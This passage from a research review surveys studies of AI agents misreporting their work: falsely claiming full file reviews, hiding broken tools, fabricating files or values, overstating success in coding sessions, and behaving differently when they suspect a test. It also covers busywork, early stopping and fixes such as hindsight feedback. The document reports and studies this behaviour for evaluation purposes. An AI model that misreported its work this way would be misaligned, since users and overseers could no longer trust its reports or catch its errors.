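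The two causes can also work together. In Lean4AgenticRL, the designers rewarded repeated attempts, and the judge accepted repeated commands as evidence of them. A goal that required a failing test to pass would have removed the first problem, and a better judge would have reduced the second.

Researchers often can't tell from an agent's behaviour alone what caused it. Composer and OpenAI's models both asked unnecessary questions. Cursor could trace Composer's habit to its reward because Cursor knew how it had scored edits. An outside researcher without the same information about OpenAI's models can't tell whether they learned to ask because people liked being consulted, because questions avoided a penalty, or for some other reason.

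## How often agents report work they did not do

If researchers have a record of what an agent did, they can count its false reports without knowing what caused them. Several groups have compared agents' reports with such records since late 2025. The rates of false reporting they found vary widely, partly because they counted different things.

### Overselling on work that is hard to check

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes his experience with AI agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left parts undone and then said it had finished. Its final message often contained a long list of what it had done, sometimes with tick marks. The list conveyed little about the result but strongly implied that nothing was missing. Some messages had a section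 on limitations, but the wording usually obscured that the agent had simply skipped part of the task.

The agent tended to skip the harder parts, where it was more likely to make a mistake and a program couldn't easily check the work. When Greenblatt asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. It could therefore work out that the task was unfinished, but he is unsure whether it used that information when it wrote the report. When an AI reviewer pointed out a gap, the agent often made excuses instead, such as a time limit that didn't exist.

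Greenblatt hypothesizes that these models have a general tendency towards apparent-success-seeking, meaning that they try to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. He suspects this tendency is a jumble of habits that scored well in training, particularly on tasks that graders found hard to check, rather than a single deliberate goal. He says he hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell direct and obviously intentional lies, though their reports on very hard tasks were often extremely misleading.

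These are one person's impressions, and he warns that his use was unusual. He often gave agents difficult, hard-to-check work and let them run unsupervised for a long time. He expects far fewer problems when a developer works closely with an agent on ordinary software tasks.

Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. His forecast covers tasks that are as demanding for future models as his own tasks were for the models of early 2026. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on work where experts disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the task.

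### Twelve models reviewing files

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench (September 2026) to measure what Greenblatt had described. It has five tasks: turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing the configuration of cloud infrastructure, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. The prompts did not pressure the agent to mislead anyone. They included a request to report how it had scoped its review, so an agent that did not mention unread files left out something the user had requested.

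Each model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews on security grounds. In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file completely unread. It falsely claimed a full review in 409 of those runs (52.8%) and did not mention the unread files in another 213 (27.5%). The researchers count both as misleading, for a combined rate of 80.4%. The table breaks this down by model.

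| Model | Runs with unread files | Of those: claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
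| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |

The ranking of models depends on whether failing to mention skipped files counts as misreporting. Grok-4.6 made the fewest explicit false claims, but it didn't mention the skipped files in two thirds of its incomplete reviews. Reading more files also didn't make a model more honest about the ones it skipped. Fable 5 covered every file more often than any other model, but it claimed a full review in 74% of the runs where it had skipped some.

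A run counted as covering a file if it read a single line of it. Only 19.3% of runs read every line that appeared in only one file, and 17.8% of the runs that covered all the files read less than half of those lines. Agents that had read under a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read almost all of it, and false claims did not come mainly from agents that had nearly finished.

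To find out whether the unread files mattered, the researchers had planted one to four defects in each task.

| Type of run | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Covered every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Falsely claimed a full review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Did not mention the gap | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Admitted the gap | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted they hadn't covered every file missed even more, so the false claim can't have caused the misses, but it does take away the user's reason to look again. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't.

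### Handing the review to other agents

An agent can cover more files by dividing the work among subagents, helper agents that each take a part and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested this in 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the other half. Models from both families were more likely to cover every file with subagents, although the gain for GPT-5.6-terra was too small to rule out chance.

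Reports on the reviews that remained incomplete did not improve with subagents. The share of these reports that were misleading rose for the Claude models and stayed at or near 100% for the GPT models. The rise for Claude may partly reflect which reviews remained incomplete. If delegation mostly helped agents complete reviews they would otherwise have reported on honestly, the misleading share among the rest would rise even if no model became less honest.

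False claims can also reach users when agents delegate work. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". *DevicesWorld* (2026), a test of agents that work across several devices, describes a failure in which one agent states that it has not created a required result but still marks its part as finished. The coordinating system then treats that step as complete.

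### How far these results extend

Smyth and colleagues designed OverclaimBench to require thorough reading of large file collections with scattered evidence, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Repeating five tasks many times gives precise rates for those tasks but little information about others, so the 80.4% isn't an estimate of how often agents mislead people in general. The results do show that the behaviour occurs with working tools, on tasks that agents can complete.

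### Reports in real coding sessions

Yang and colleagues (November 2026) studied ordinary work rather than designed tasks. They drew a random sample from SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that developers had agreed to log publicly, and took one report from each session. They compared 435 work reports with the agent's records up to that point. They marked a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond what the records established, but not merely because the agent hadn't run a test.

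By this standard, 162 of the reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more. The researchers lacked the records to judge some claims but kept those reports in the total, so the true share could be higher.

Yang and colleagues sorted 339 false claims by agents into four categories, with a few claims in more than one. The claims came from a separate collection of cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the problem.

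| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent wrote "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong branch |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent called a new release healthy because of a check on the old one |

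Agents overstated their success in several ways. In 110 claims, the agent said that something was entirely complete or correct when a required part was not. In 71, it promised that the code would work under a condition it didn't handle. In 56, it treated a real but limited result as proof of a broader claim. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was supposed to run in. It then assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but the plugin hung when the user tried it immediately afterwards.

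Many of these agents had done real work. The one that pushed to the wrong branch had merged the changes and passed 225 tests. Cases like this are harder to catch than a report on 80 files from an agent that opened 11, because most of what the user checks is genuine. The categories may still under-represent errors that are hard to notice, because a case was counted only if the user objected and the agent conceded.

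False claims also take time to deal with after someone notices them. Yang and colleagues measured that time for 286 of the admitted cases.

| Cost per case | Average | Median | Highest tenth of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further turns by the user | 4.3 | 3 | 9 or more |
| Tool calls by the agent | 35 | 19 | 86 or more |
| Recorded agent time | 12.7 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 32 minutes or more |

The recorded time includes the agent's responses and tool use but not the time users spent reading, testing or thinking, so it understates the full delay. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. Excluding the first complaint in each case, the figure was still 30.7%. Some of this dissatisfaction was probably with the broken software, which would have annoyed users even if the agent had described it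 honestly.

### False reports that developers noticed

A larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, including the SWE-chat sessions. It counted only episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done, which it identified using an AI model. Agents misreported their own work in 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes. Only ignoring an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading the request (26.95%) were more common.

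This is about 3,600 misreported episodes, or one for every six sessions on average. Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in more than a third of the reports they sampled. The definitions and the mix of sessions differ, but part of the gap probably comes from false claims that no developer challenged.

Agents seldom corrected themselves. Tang and colleagues could see how 1,504 of the episodes ended, across all kinds of problems. The agent fixed the problem without prompting in 3% of these episodes and after the developer objected in 91%.

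Between February 2025 and April 2026, misreporting made up a growing share of problems, but the overall rate of problems per user message fell, so false reports did not necessarily become more frequent. The growing share may also reflect a change in how developers use agents. Misreporting accounted for 26.66% of episodes in command-line sessions, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks, and 20.36% in code editors, and the number of command-line sessions grew over the period. When the researchers analysed the two settings separately, they found no statistically significant rise in either.

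### When the task is impossible

Overclaiming is easier to detect when a task can't be done, because any claim to have done it is false. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks, each with an obstacle such as a broken tool or a missing file.

| Obstacle | Behaviour counted | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has no working tool to read the file | Answered without disclosing the problem | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
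| The file lacks the necessary information | Answered without disclosing the problem | 76.4% | 55.0% to 90.0% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Silently used the other file | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90.0% |
| The agent has no tool to download the file | Did not report the failed download | 72.1% | 30.0% to 97.5% |
| The file does not exist online | Did not report the failed download | 60.7% | 0% to 82.5% |

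In the two download tasks, agents also wrote a fake file and passed it off as the real one, in 22.3% of cases for one task and 45.0% for the other. The researchers didn't count a fake if the agent hinted anywhere that it had invented the contents. Some logs show that the agent had the correct information just before it gave a false answer. In one medical task, the log recorded "Dose found: None", and the agent then gave a specific dose.

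Some of the instructions required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which left little room to report a problem. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models, the share of answers that concealed the problem fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%, so part of the original rate came from the conflict between following the format and admitting failure. Explicitly telling the same models to report problems and not to guess also helped, but they still concealed 25–50% of failures.

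Whether agents fabricate results also depends on how a tool reports errors. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents invented a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response explicitly marked the call as failed. When it did, agents reported the failure honestly. Guo and colleagues had suspected something similar, since an agent can mistake an error message in ordinary text for a minor glitch to work around.

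The models in Guo and colleagues' study are now old. One of them, GPT-5, always disclosed that a file didn't exist online but concealed a broken file reader in 62.5% of cases. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to admit failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench, where the tasks were possible but tedious. Models that admit when an obstacle blocks them may not admit when they stop early.

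### Searches, patient cases and building other agents

In searches, an agent often can't be sure that it has found everything. *SearchAtlas* (2026) notes that search agents may settle on an answer before checking every condition in the question. Its sources include Ko and colleagues, who call the problem "illusory completion". For example, an agent asked for a novelist who trained as a doctor and won a particular prize might confirm the prize but never check the medical training.

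*MExAS* (2026) audited the final messages of 300 runs in which some of the newest models carried out searches meant to be exhaustive. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra, working in the company's Codex tool, gave no sign that their search might be incomplete in 184 of 200 runs. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 acknowledged this possibility in 72 of 100 runs and mentioned some other caveat about its method in 27. In one of the other 16 OpenAI runs, the agent disclosed that it had individually reviewed only 6,150 of 145,478 records. The audit measured whether messages disclosed possible gaps, so the 184 that did not were not necessarily false.

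In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents handle long cases on behalf of patients. Agents clearly claimed completion in 717 closing summaries, but 233 of these (32%) came from runs that had missed a required outcome. Agents ended 744 of the 1,053 incomplete runs themselves, and only 219 reached the limit on actions. In most incomplete runs, the agent had done part of the work, and it fell short mainly because it hadn't found out how to complete the case. Some of the false claims may be honest mistakes, since an agent that never discovered a necessary step could have believed its own summary.

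In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents. The researchers compared 61 final reports with the coding agents' own records, and in nine (15%) the agent claimed to have completed something when its records showed otherwise. This rate is low considering how badly the products worked. Eleven of the newly built agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples their builders could see, but averaged 9.9 on hidden ones. A builder that reported success on the visible examples was describing its records accurately, even though its product did badly on the hidden ones.

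All nine false reports erred in the builder's favour, and the records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure. This pattern fits Greenblatt's hypothesis better than simple confusion, though nine cases are too few to be conclusive. The modified agents that builders delivered also made false reports. In 13 of 33 cases, the agent reported outcomes that its own logs or saved data contradicted. One declared its run complete with four of the five required output categories empty.

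### Developers' own tests

Developers have begun to test models for overclaiming before release. Anthropic describes its safety tests in documents called system cards, and Smyth and colleagues note that the cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarises the card for Claude Fable 5, reports that the model wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. But Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of 100 OverclaimBench runs. The tasks differ, so the results don't conflict, but a developer who saw only the coding result would have little reason to expect so many false claims of review.

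Newer models are not always more honest. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often followed instructions to lie. Since the test measured only instructed lying, it may not predict how the model describes its own work.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts contained internal signs that the model took the situation for a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If it makes models report more carefully, laboratory tests will underestimate how often they report work they did not do. The sessions that Yang and colleagues sampled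 largely avoid this problem, because the developers were doing real work.

### Why the rates differ

The main figures answer different questions.

| Study | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | An explicit false claim of a full review | Incomplete reviews | 52.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Any false or unsupported claim | Sampled work reports | 37.2% |
| *BABA-Bench* | A missed outcome | Summaries that claimed completion | 32% |
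| Tang and colleagues | Misreported work | Episodes in which a developer objected | 22.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | A completion claim that the agent's records contradict | Final reports by builders | 15% |

In OverclaimBench, agents falsely claimed to have reviewed every file in 409 runs, which is 52.8% of the incomplete reviews and 35.9% of all reviews. Someone who reads "I reviewed every file" needs a third figure, the share of such claims that are false. That share is more than half, because even if the agent had made the claim in all 366 runs that did cover every file, 409 of the 775 claims would be false.

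**Difficulty.** Suppose an agent falsely claims to have finished half of the tasks it fails to finish. If it finishes 95% of its tasks, 2.5% of its reports will contain a false claim. If it finishes 40%, that share rises to 30%, even though the agent is just as honest about its failures. A developer who gives agents harder tasks as they improve could therefore see as many false reports as before.

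The studies define false reports differently. Yang and colleagues' rate covers errors of very different importance, from a wrong number of to-do items to a release that never reached users. Smyth and colleagues counted only errors about which files the agent had read. *BABA-Bench* compared claims with the real outcome, while Wang and colleagues compared them with the builder's records, so a sincere mistake that counts as false in *BABA-Bench* often would not in Wang and colleagues' study.

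Guo and colleagues deliberately created obstacles, and Smyth and colleagues chose tasks that produced the behaviour. Yang and colleagues' random sample is the closest of these to everyday use, but it includes only developers who were willing to publish their sessions, and sessions that ended with abandoned work may have left no log. Since failed work gives an agent more opportunity to overclaim, the sample may understate how often agents do so.

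**The software around the model.** An agent's instructions, tools and error messages come from its harness, the program that connects the model to its environment. Smyth and colleagues ran most of the proprietary models in different harnesses, so their table compares combinations of model and software. For example, Sonnet 5 chose to use subagents in 61 of 100 runs, whereas Opus 5 apparently doesn't use them unless someone asks. The harness can also affect how often an agent fails at its task. GPT-5.5 used Codex to build an agent that scored 21.8 on AgentSWE's task of translating scientific PDFs, and used another harness, OpenCode, to build one that scored 42.8. Each score comes from a single attempt, and repeated attempts with the same model and harness also gave very different scores.

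## Progress messages and unneeded work

An agent can waste a user's time and money without making any false claims, by posting a running commentary, repeating a check that has already passed, writing documents nobody requested or building features the task doesn't need. These behaviours are harder to count than false reports. A false report can be identified by comparing it with the transcript, but judging whether a step was needed requires knowing what would have happened without it. Few researchers have tested this, so much of the evidence comes from users' complaints and developers' advice about their own models.

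### Progress updates by design

Agents send many progress messages because developers train or instruct them to. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025), the company trained the model to tell users its plans, decisions and reasons so that they could supervise it better. A sample instruction in the guide requires an update at least every 6 steps or 8 tool calls, whichever comes first. Each update must give at least one concrete outcome, such as something the agent found or confirmed, and the final recap must account for every item in the plan. These rules discourage empty updates, but the minimum frequency still requires an agent to post when it has nothing to report.

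Some updates are only meant to make waiting easier. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends starting longer tasks with a short message that acknowledges the request and gives the first step, because this can improve "perceived responsiveness without changing the underlying task". Willison (2026), in the blog post *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, agrees that such messages make it seem less like the model has crashed during a long task. This helps users, but it may also raise their ratings through the labour illusion.

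The amount of commentary varies between models, even from the same company. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says that this model readily announces what it is about to do, and that its messages during agentic work are often longer than those of earlier models. Anthropic suggests asking for one sentence at the start, then an update only when the agent finds something important or changes direction. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that Fable 5.1 writes fewer updates than its predecessor, so users may see it go quiet for minutes. These opposite changes suggest that training on approval doesn't always push models towards more commentary.

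Updates can also stop an agent from finishing. OpenAI advises developers using GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, to remove all instructions that ask for an initial plan or status updates, because these can make the model stop before the work is done. Similarly, Fable 5.1 sometimes ends its turn by describing the next step, or by asking permission for something the user has already requested, and the step remains undone until the user replies.

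Anthropic's suggested fix opens with a sentence telling Fable 5.1 that the user isn't watching in real time and can't answer questions. That sentence accounts for much of the improvement, so the model seems to check in partly because it treats the user as present. Anthropic also warns that Fable 5.1 may run a command just to show the user its output, even in products that hide such output, where the command neither advances the task nor informs anyone.

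### Do updates help users catch mistakes?

The main argument for progress updates is that they let users step in before a mistake does much harm. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents every day. Ten often watched their agents to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped a run after noticing the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But participants mostly found the agents' records of their steps illegible, and one who couldn't evaluate them said, "I basically trust it."

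*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether records of an agent's actions help people find errors. In the first study, 12 people supervised an agent that works in a web browser and describes each action. The final result was still wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to compare ticket prices. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the shopping cart and believed it, although the cart showed only two.

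The researchers then tried three ways to summarise an agent's work. People found the most errors with a summary organised around the task's requirements, and the fewest with a flowchart of the process. A final study with 12 people tested a new interface that listed those requirements and the agent's assumptions. The table gives the interface's effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary.

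| Measure | Effect of the new interface |
|---|---|
| Time taken to find errors | −0.65 |
| Accuracy of the final judgement | +0.18 |
| Confidence in the agent when the person missed an error | +0.85 |

The researchers don't consider the gain in accuracy meaningful, and a study this small could easily miss a modest improvement. The increase in misplaced confidence is more worrying. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A description of the steps can therefore reassure users without helping them check the result.

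More feedback doesn't always increase trust. *Sidekick* (2026) tested several kinds of feedback from computer-use agents. Participants found the richest kind more helpful for stepping in on time, but their trust and confidence were similar in every condition. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) found that sparse visual feedback from a robot raised average trust from 4.56 to 5.52 in a sorting task, while richer feedback had no statistically reliable effect. In a shelving task, no kind of feedback reliably affected trust.

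Users can also do more than read updates. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people helped an agent plan and carry out everyday tasks. Their involvement could improve the results, but it took considerable mental effort and didn't make them better at judging when to trust the outcome.

*From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that communication affects results. In the study, people worked alongside agents in a simulated environment. Agents that never communicated needed many more steps to reach the goal because they and their partners didn't share information. Agents that communicated constantly also needed extra steps because they kept interrupting the work. The most efficient agents communicated only when it was useful. A coding agent working alone has less need to coordinate, so it may do best communicating less.

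Updates may be more useful if they show users the decisions an agent has made for them. Pu and colleagues built a side panel that lists these decisions during a run and tested it with 16 people. The panel helped participants notice details they had forgotten to specify, which they would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product. But it also increased their mental workload, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to the main task.

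### How much progress messages reveal

A progress update can help a user only if it is accurate. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, asked models to report their progress at several points in a task. Most became less accurate once work was under way and recovered when the task was done. The newest models stayed accurate in the middle but became too cautious near the end. Some agent software uses these reports to decide whether to continue, so an agent that is slow to recognise it has finished could do unneeded work.

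Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed the 5,851 coding sessions in SWE-chat, the collection that Yang and colleagues sampled. On average, an agent's final report referred to about one in eleven of its actions. Such low coverage isn't necessarily a fault, because a report that listed every file the agent read would be tedious. But reports on sessions that later needed human correction covered about the same share of actions as other reports, so a user couldn't tell from a report's coverage whether to look more closely.

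Also, the further the agent departed from its original plan, the more its reports resembled that plan rather than what it had done. A user who reads the plan at the start and the report at the end could therefore miss the change. OpenAI's sample instruction for GPT-5.1 addresses this by requiring the agent to say explicitly when it changes its plan.

### Unrequested documents, tests and code

Users have reported striking cases of over-building. mcp.directory's *Stop Claude Code from over-engineering* quotes a Reddit user who inherited a project with 309,000 lines of code and 240,000 lines of documentation. The project stored more than 40 secrets, such as passwords, but needed only two. This is one person's description of someone else's project, and it doesn't show how much of the excess the original developer had asked for.

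Anthropic's guides are stronger evidence that the behaviour is common enough to matter, because a company has little reason to invent faults in its own products. The table combines Anthropic's guides to Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, its *Prompting best practices*, and its advice for Fable 5.

| Model | Unneeded work |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Extra files, unnecessary abstractions and options nobody requested |
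| Claude Opus 4.6 | Subagents for searches that a single command could do faster |
| Claude Fable 5 | Discussion of options it won't use, elaborate descriptions of changes, and comments that narrate the next line of code |
| Claude Opus 5 | Overlong documents, steps outside the request and, when prompted to verify its work, too many checks |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Fixes to nearby code and more test files than a change needs |

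OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* gives similar guidance for the company's newest models, including sample instructions to skip new tests unless they serve a specific purpose and to avoid unnecessary layers of code. None of these guides reports how often the behaviour occurs.

Anthropic reports that when it told Fable 5.1 to leave out unrequested additions and save only the tests a task called for, both kinds of extra code fell substantially, with no measurable change in how often the model succeeded. It also reports that removing instructions for Opus 5 to verify its work reduced wasted tokens "with no loss in quality", because the model already checks its work without being told to. Anthropic hasn't published the figures behind either result, so outsiders can't tell how much work was wasted or how small a loss in quality Anthropic's tests could have detected.

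In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, agents used a structured task list to track progress in 1,211 sessions. They created or updated items 24,066 times, or about 20 times per session, which is equivalent to nearly 7% of the tool calls in the whole collection. Some of these updates probably helped the agents keep their place or helped users follow the work, so the figure doesn't measure waste. The clearest measurement of waste remains the Lean4AgenticRL experiment, in which an agent trained without a penalty for repetition made more tool calls but solved fewer problems.

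Agents that talk to each other can create work that nobody wants. The journalist Evan Ratliff, who staffed a start-up with AI agents in 2025, wrote in *Wired* that his joke about a company outing led them to exchange more than 150 messages planning it. They stopped only when the $30 of credit for their messages ran out. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

It is also unclear how much of the extra work comes from training. Developers sometimes ask for it without realising, for example by keeping instructions written for older models that needed reminders to check their work. Anthropic's general guide recommends asking for "as many relevant features and interactions as possible" when a user wants an elaborate design. An agent may also keep adding things because nobody has told it what a finished result looks like. Graders who favour thorough-looking work could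 also have encouraged the habit, but none of these guides identifies a reward that did so.

### Pressure to do less

Developers often also push models to be concise, because longer responses cost more. Singhal, the Amazon scientist, told Nolan that too much of this pressure makes models quietly do less than users asked. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.1 could be so concise that its answers were incomplete, and that it sometimes ended long tasks early.

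Greenblatt suspects that training can reward agents for stopping early. In his post for Redwood Research, he notes that Opus 4.5 often finished just before its context window filled up. He suggests that training may have penalised long runs, or that runs had failed when they exceeded the limit. He is guessing from the model's behaviour, since he didn't have access to its training.

Laurenzo's audit of Claude Code provides more detailed evidence of an agent doing less. Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that her sessions involved complex engineering work and included 234,760 tool calls. The average number of times the agent read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. An automated check looked for signs that the agent was stopping early, avoiding responsibility or asking for permission. It found none before 8 March 2026, but an average of 10 a day for the rest of the month.

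Reading less code isn't always worse, because some of the earlier reading may have been unnecessary. But the agent also began rewriting whole files more often instead of making targeted edits, and Laurenzo concluded that the agent was unusable for complex engineering. The daily count is harder to interpret, because it also depends on how much her team used the tool.

Changes to what users could see made the problem harder to diagnose. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said on Hacker News that Anthropic had begun to hide the model's reasoning in the interface, but that this didn't affect the reasoning itself. Less visible reasoning was therefore poor evidence that the model was thinking less, but hiding the reasoning couldn't explain why the agent read less code.

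The table gives details of the three product changes that Anthropic blamed.

| Change in 2026 | Reason for it | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Long delays that made the interface seem frozen | 4 March | 7 April |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | An attempt to make resumed sessions faster | 26 March | 10 April |
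| Limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final responses | Excessive length | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic introduced the word limit only in mid-April, so it can't explain the decline that Laurenzo measured in March. The reduction in reasoning effort fits the timing much better, since it came four days before the automated check began to find problems. The bug could have contributed only in the last few days of March. The main cause was therefore probably pressure to reduce delay and computation, not pressure to write shorter messages.

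Still, limiting the length of messages can make a model perform worse. Anthropic tested the word limit for several weeks and saw no decline, but performance later fell by 3% on one of a broader set of evaluations. Anthropic doesn't explain how the limit caused this. The text between tool calls may help the model as well as the user, because the model can refer back to it later.

The reduction in reasoning effort also shows when a progress message is worthwhile. Users had complained partly because the interface seemed frozen, and Anthropic responded by making the model think less. A short status message might have addressed that complaint without affecting the work, though it wouldn't have made the model faster or cheaper.

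### A test for busywork

A step is busywork if removing it would change neither the result nor the user's ability to check the result. The second condition matters because a note that a feature is untested doesn't improve the code, but the user needs it.

| Step | If the agent left it out, would the result be worse? | Would the user find it harder to check? |
|---|---|---|
| Running a passed test again with nothing changed | No, unless the test is unreliable | No |
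| Writing a temporary script to try out a fix | Often | Usually not |
| Announcing that the work is going well | No | No |
| Reporting a change of plan | Not directly, but the user might have objected | Yes |
| Adding permanent tests that nobody requested | Not measurably for Fable 5.1 | Perhaps, but there would be less to review |

A single run isn't enough to judge whether a check is useful. Most checks find nothing, and removing one that found nothing would leave that run's result unchanged. A check is worth making if, on average, it saves more time than it takes. Suppose 10% of an agent's changes contain a fault, each undetected fault takes up 60 minutes of the user's time, and a test detects 90% of faults. Running the test then saves an average of 0.10 × 0.90 × 60 = 5.4 minutes. A different test that detects 90% of the remaining faults saves only about half a minute more, and running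 the first test again saves nothing if its result never varies. If each test takes two minutes of the user's time, only the first is worth running.

An instruction that improves one model's results can produce busywork in the next version. Anthropic recommends asking most Claude models to check their work before finishing, because this reliably catches errors, but advises against it for Opus 5.

Developers who apply the test also need to measure the right results. Anthropic's word limit seemed harmless until the company ran more evaluations. Similarly, an unrequested test file might make no difference to the current task but catch a fault six months later. It might also take more work to maintain than it saves. Measuring the success rate at the end of the task would miss both effects.

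Whether a message helps someone check the work depends on who reads it and when. A note that the agent is searching a particular folder is useful to someone watching, who can redirect the agent, but not to someone who returns an hour later. OpenAI tells developers using GPT-6.2 that the final answer must make sense on its own, because the interface collapses earlier updates once that answer appears. An agent that mentions an important problem only in an earlier update could therefore leave the user unaware of it.

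## Ways to reward results instead of appearances

Developers can repair ratings after they are given by correcting a biased reward model or allowing for what an evaluator couldn't see. They can also change what goes into the ratings by waiting to rate work until its consequences have appeared, rewarding agents for admitting failure, or giving the evaluator the records behind a report. After training, users can add their own checks.

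### Waiting for the outcome

A user who rates an agent at the end of a session has to predict how useful the work will be, and the agent's messages can influence that prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues, who also ran the shop experiment on false product claims, tested a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

In a similar simulated shop, a customer asks the assistant about a feature they need, such as 8K resolution, and decides whether to buy. A language model simulates what happens next, for example that the new television turns out not to have 8K resolution. An evaluator compares the service with another one only after this simulation. During training, the evaluator was also a language model, and the researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for each kind of advice.

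A false claim can persuade the customer to buy the television, but it can't improve the simulated outcome, because the simulator doesn't use the conversation. The simulator may make mistakes, but the assistant can't bias them in its favour.

The researchers measured how well each purchase served the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.8. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B.

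| When the evaluator gave feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Value to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training the assistant on immediate feedback produced almost perfect customer satisfaction but left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. Training it on feedback given after customers saw simulated outcomes of their choices made it useful, even when the simulator was a small model.

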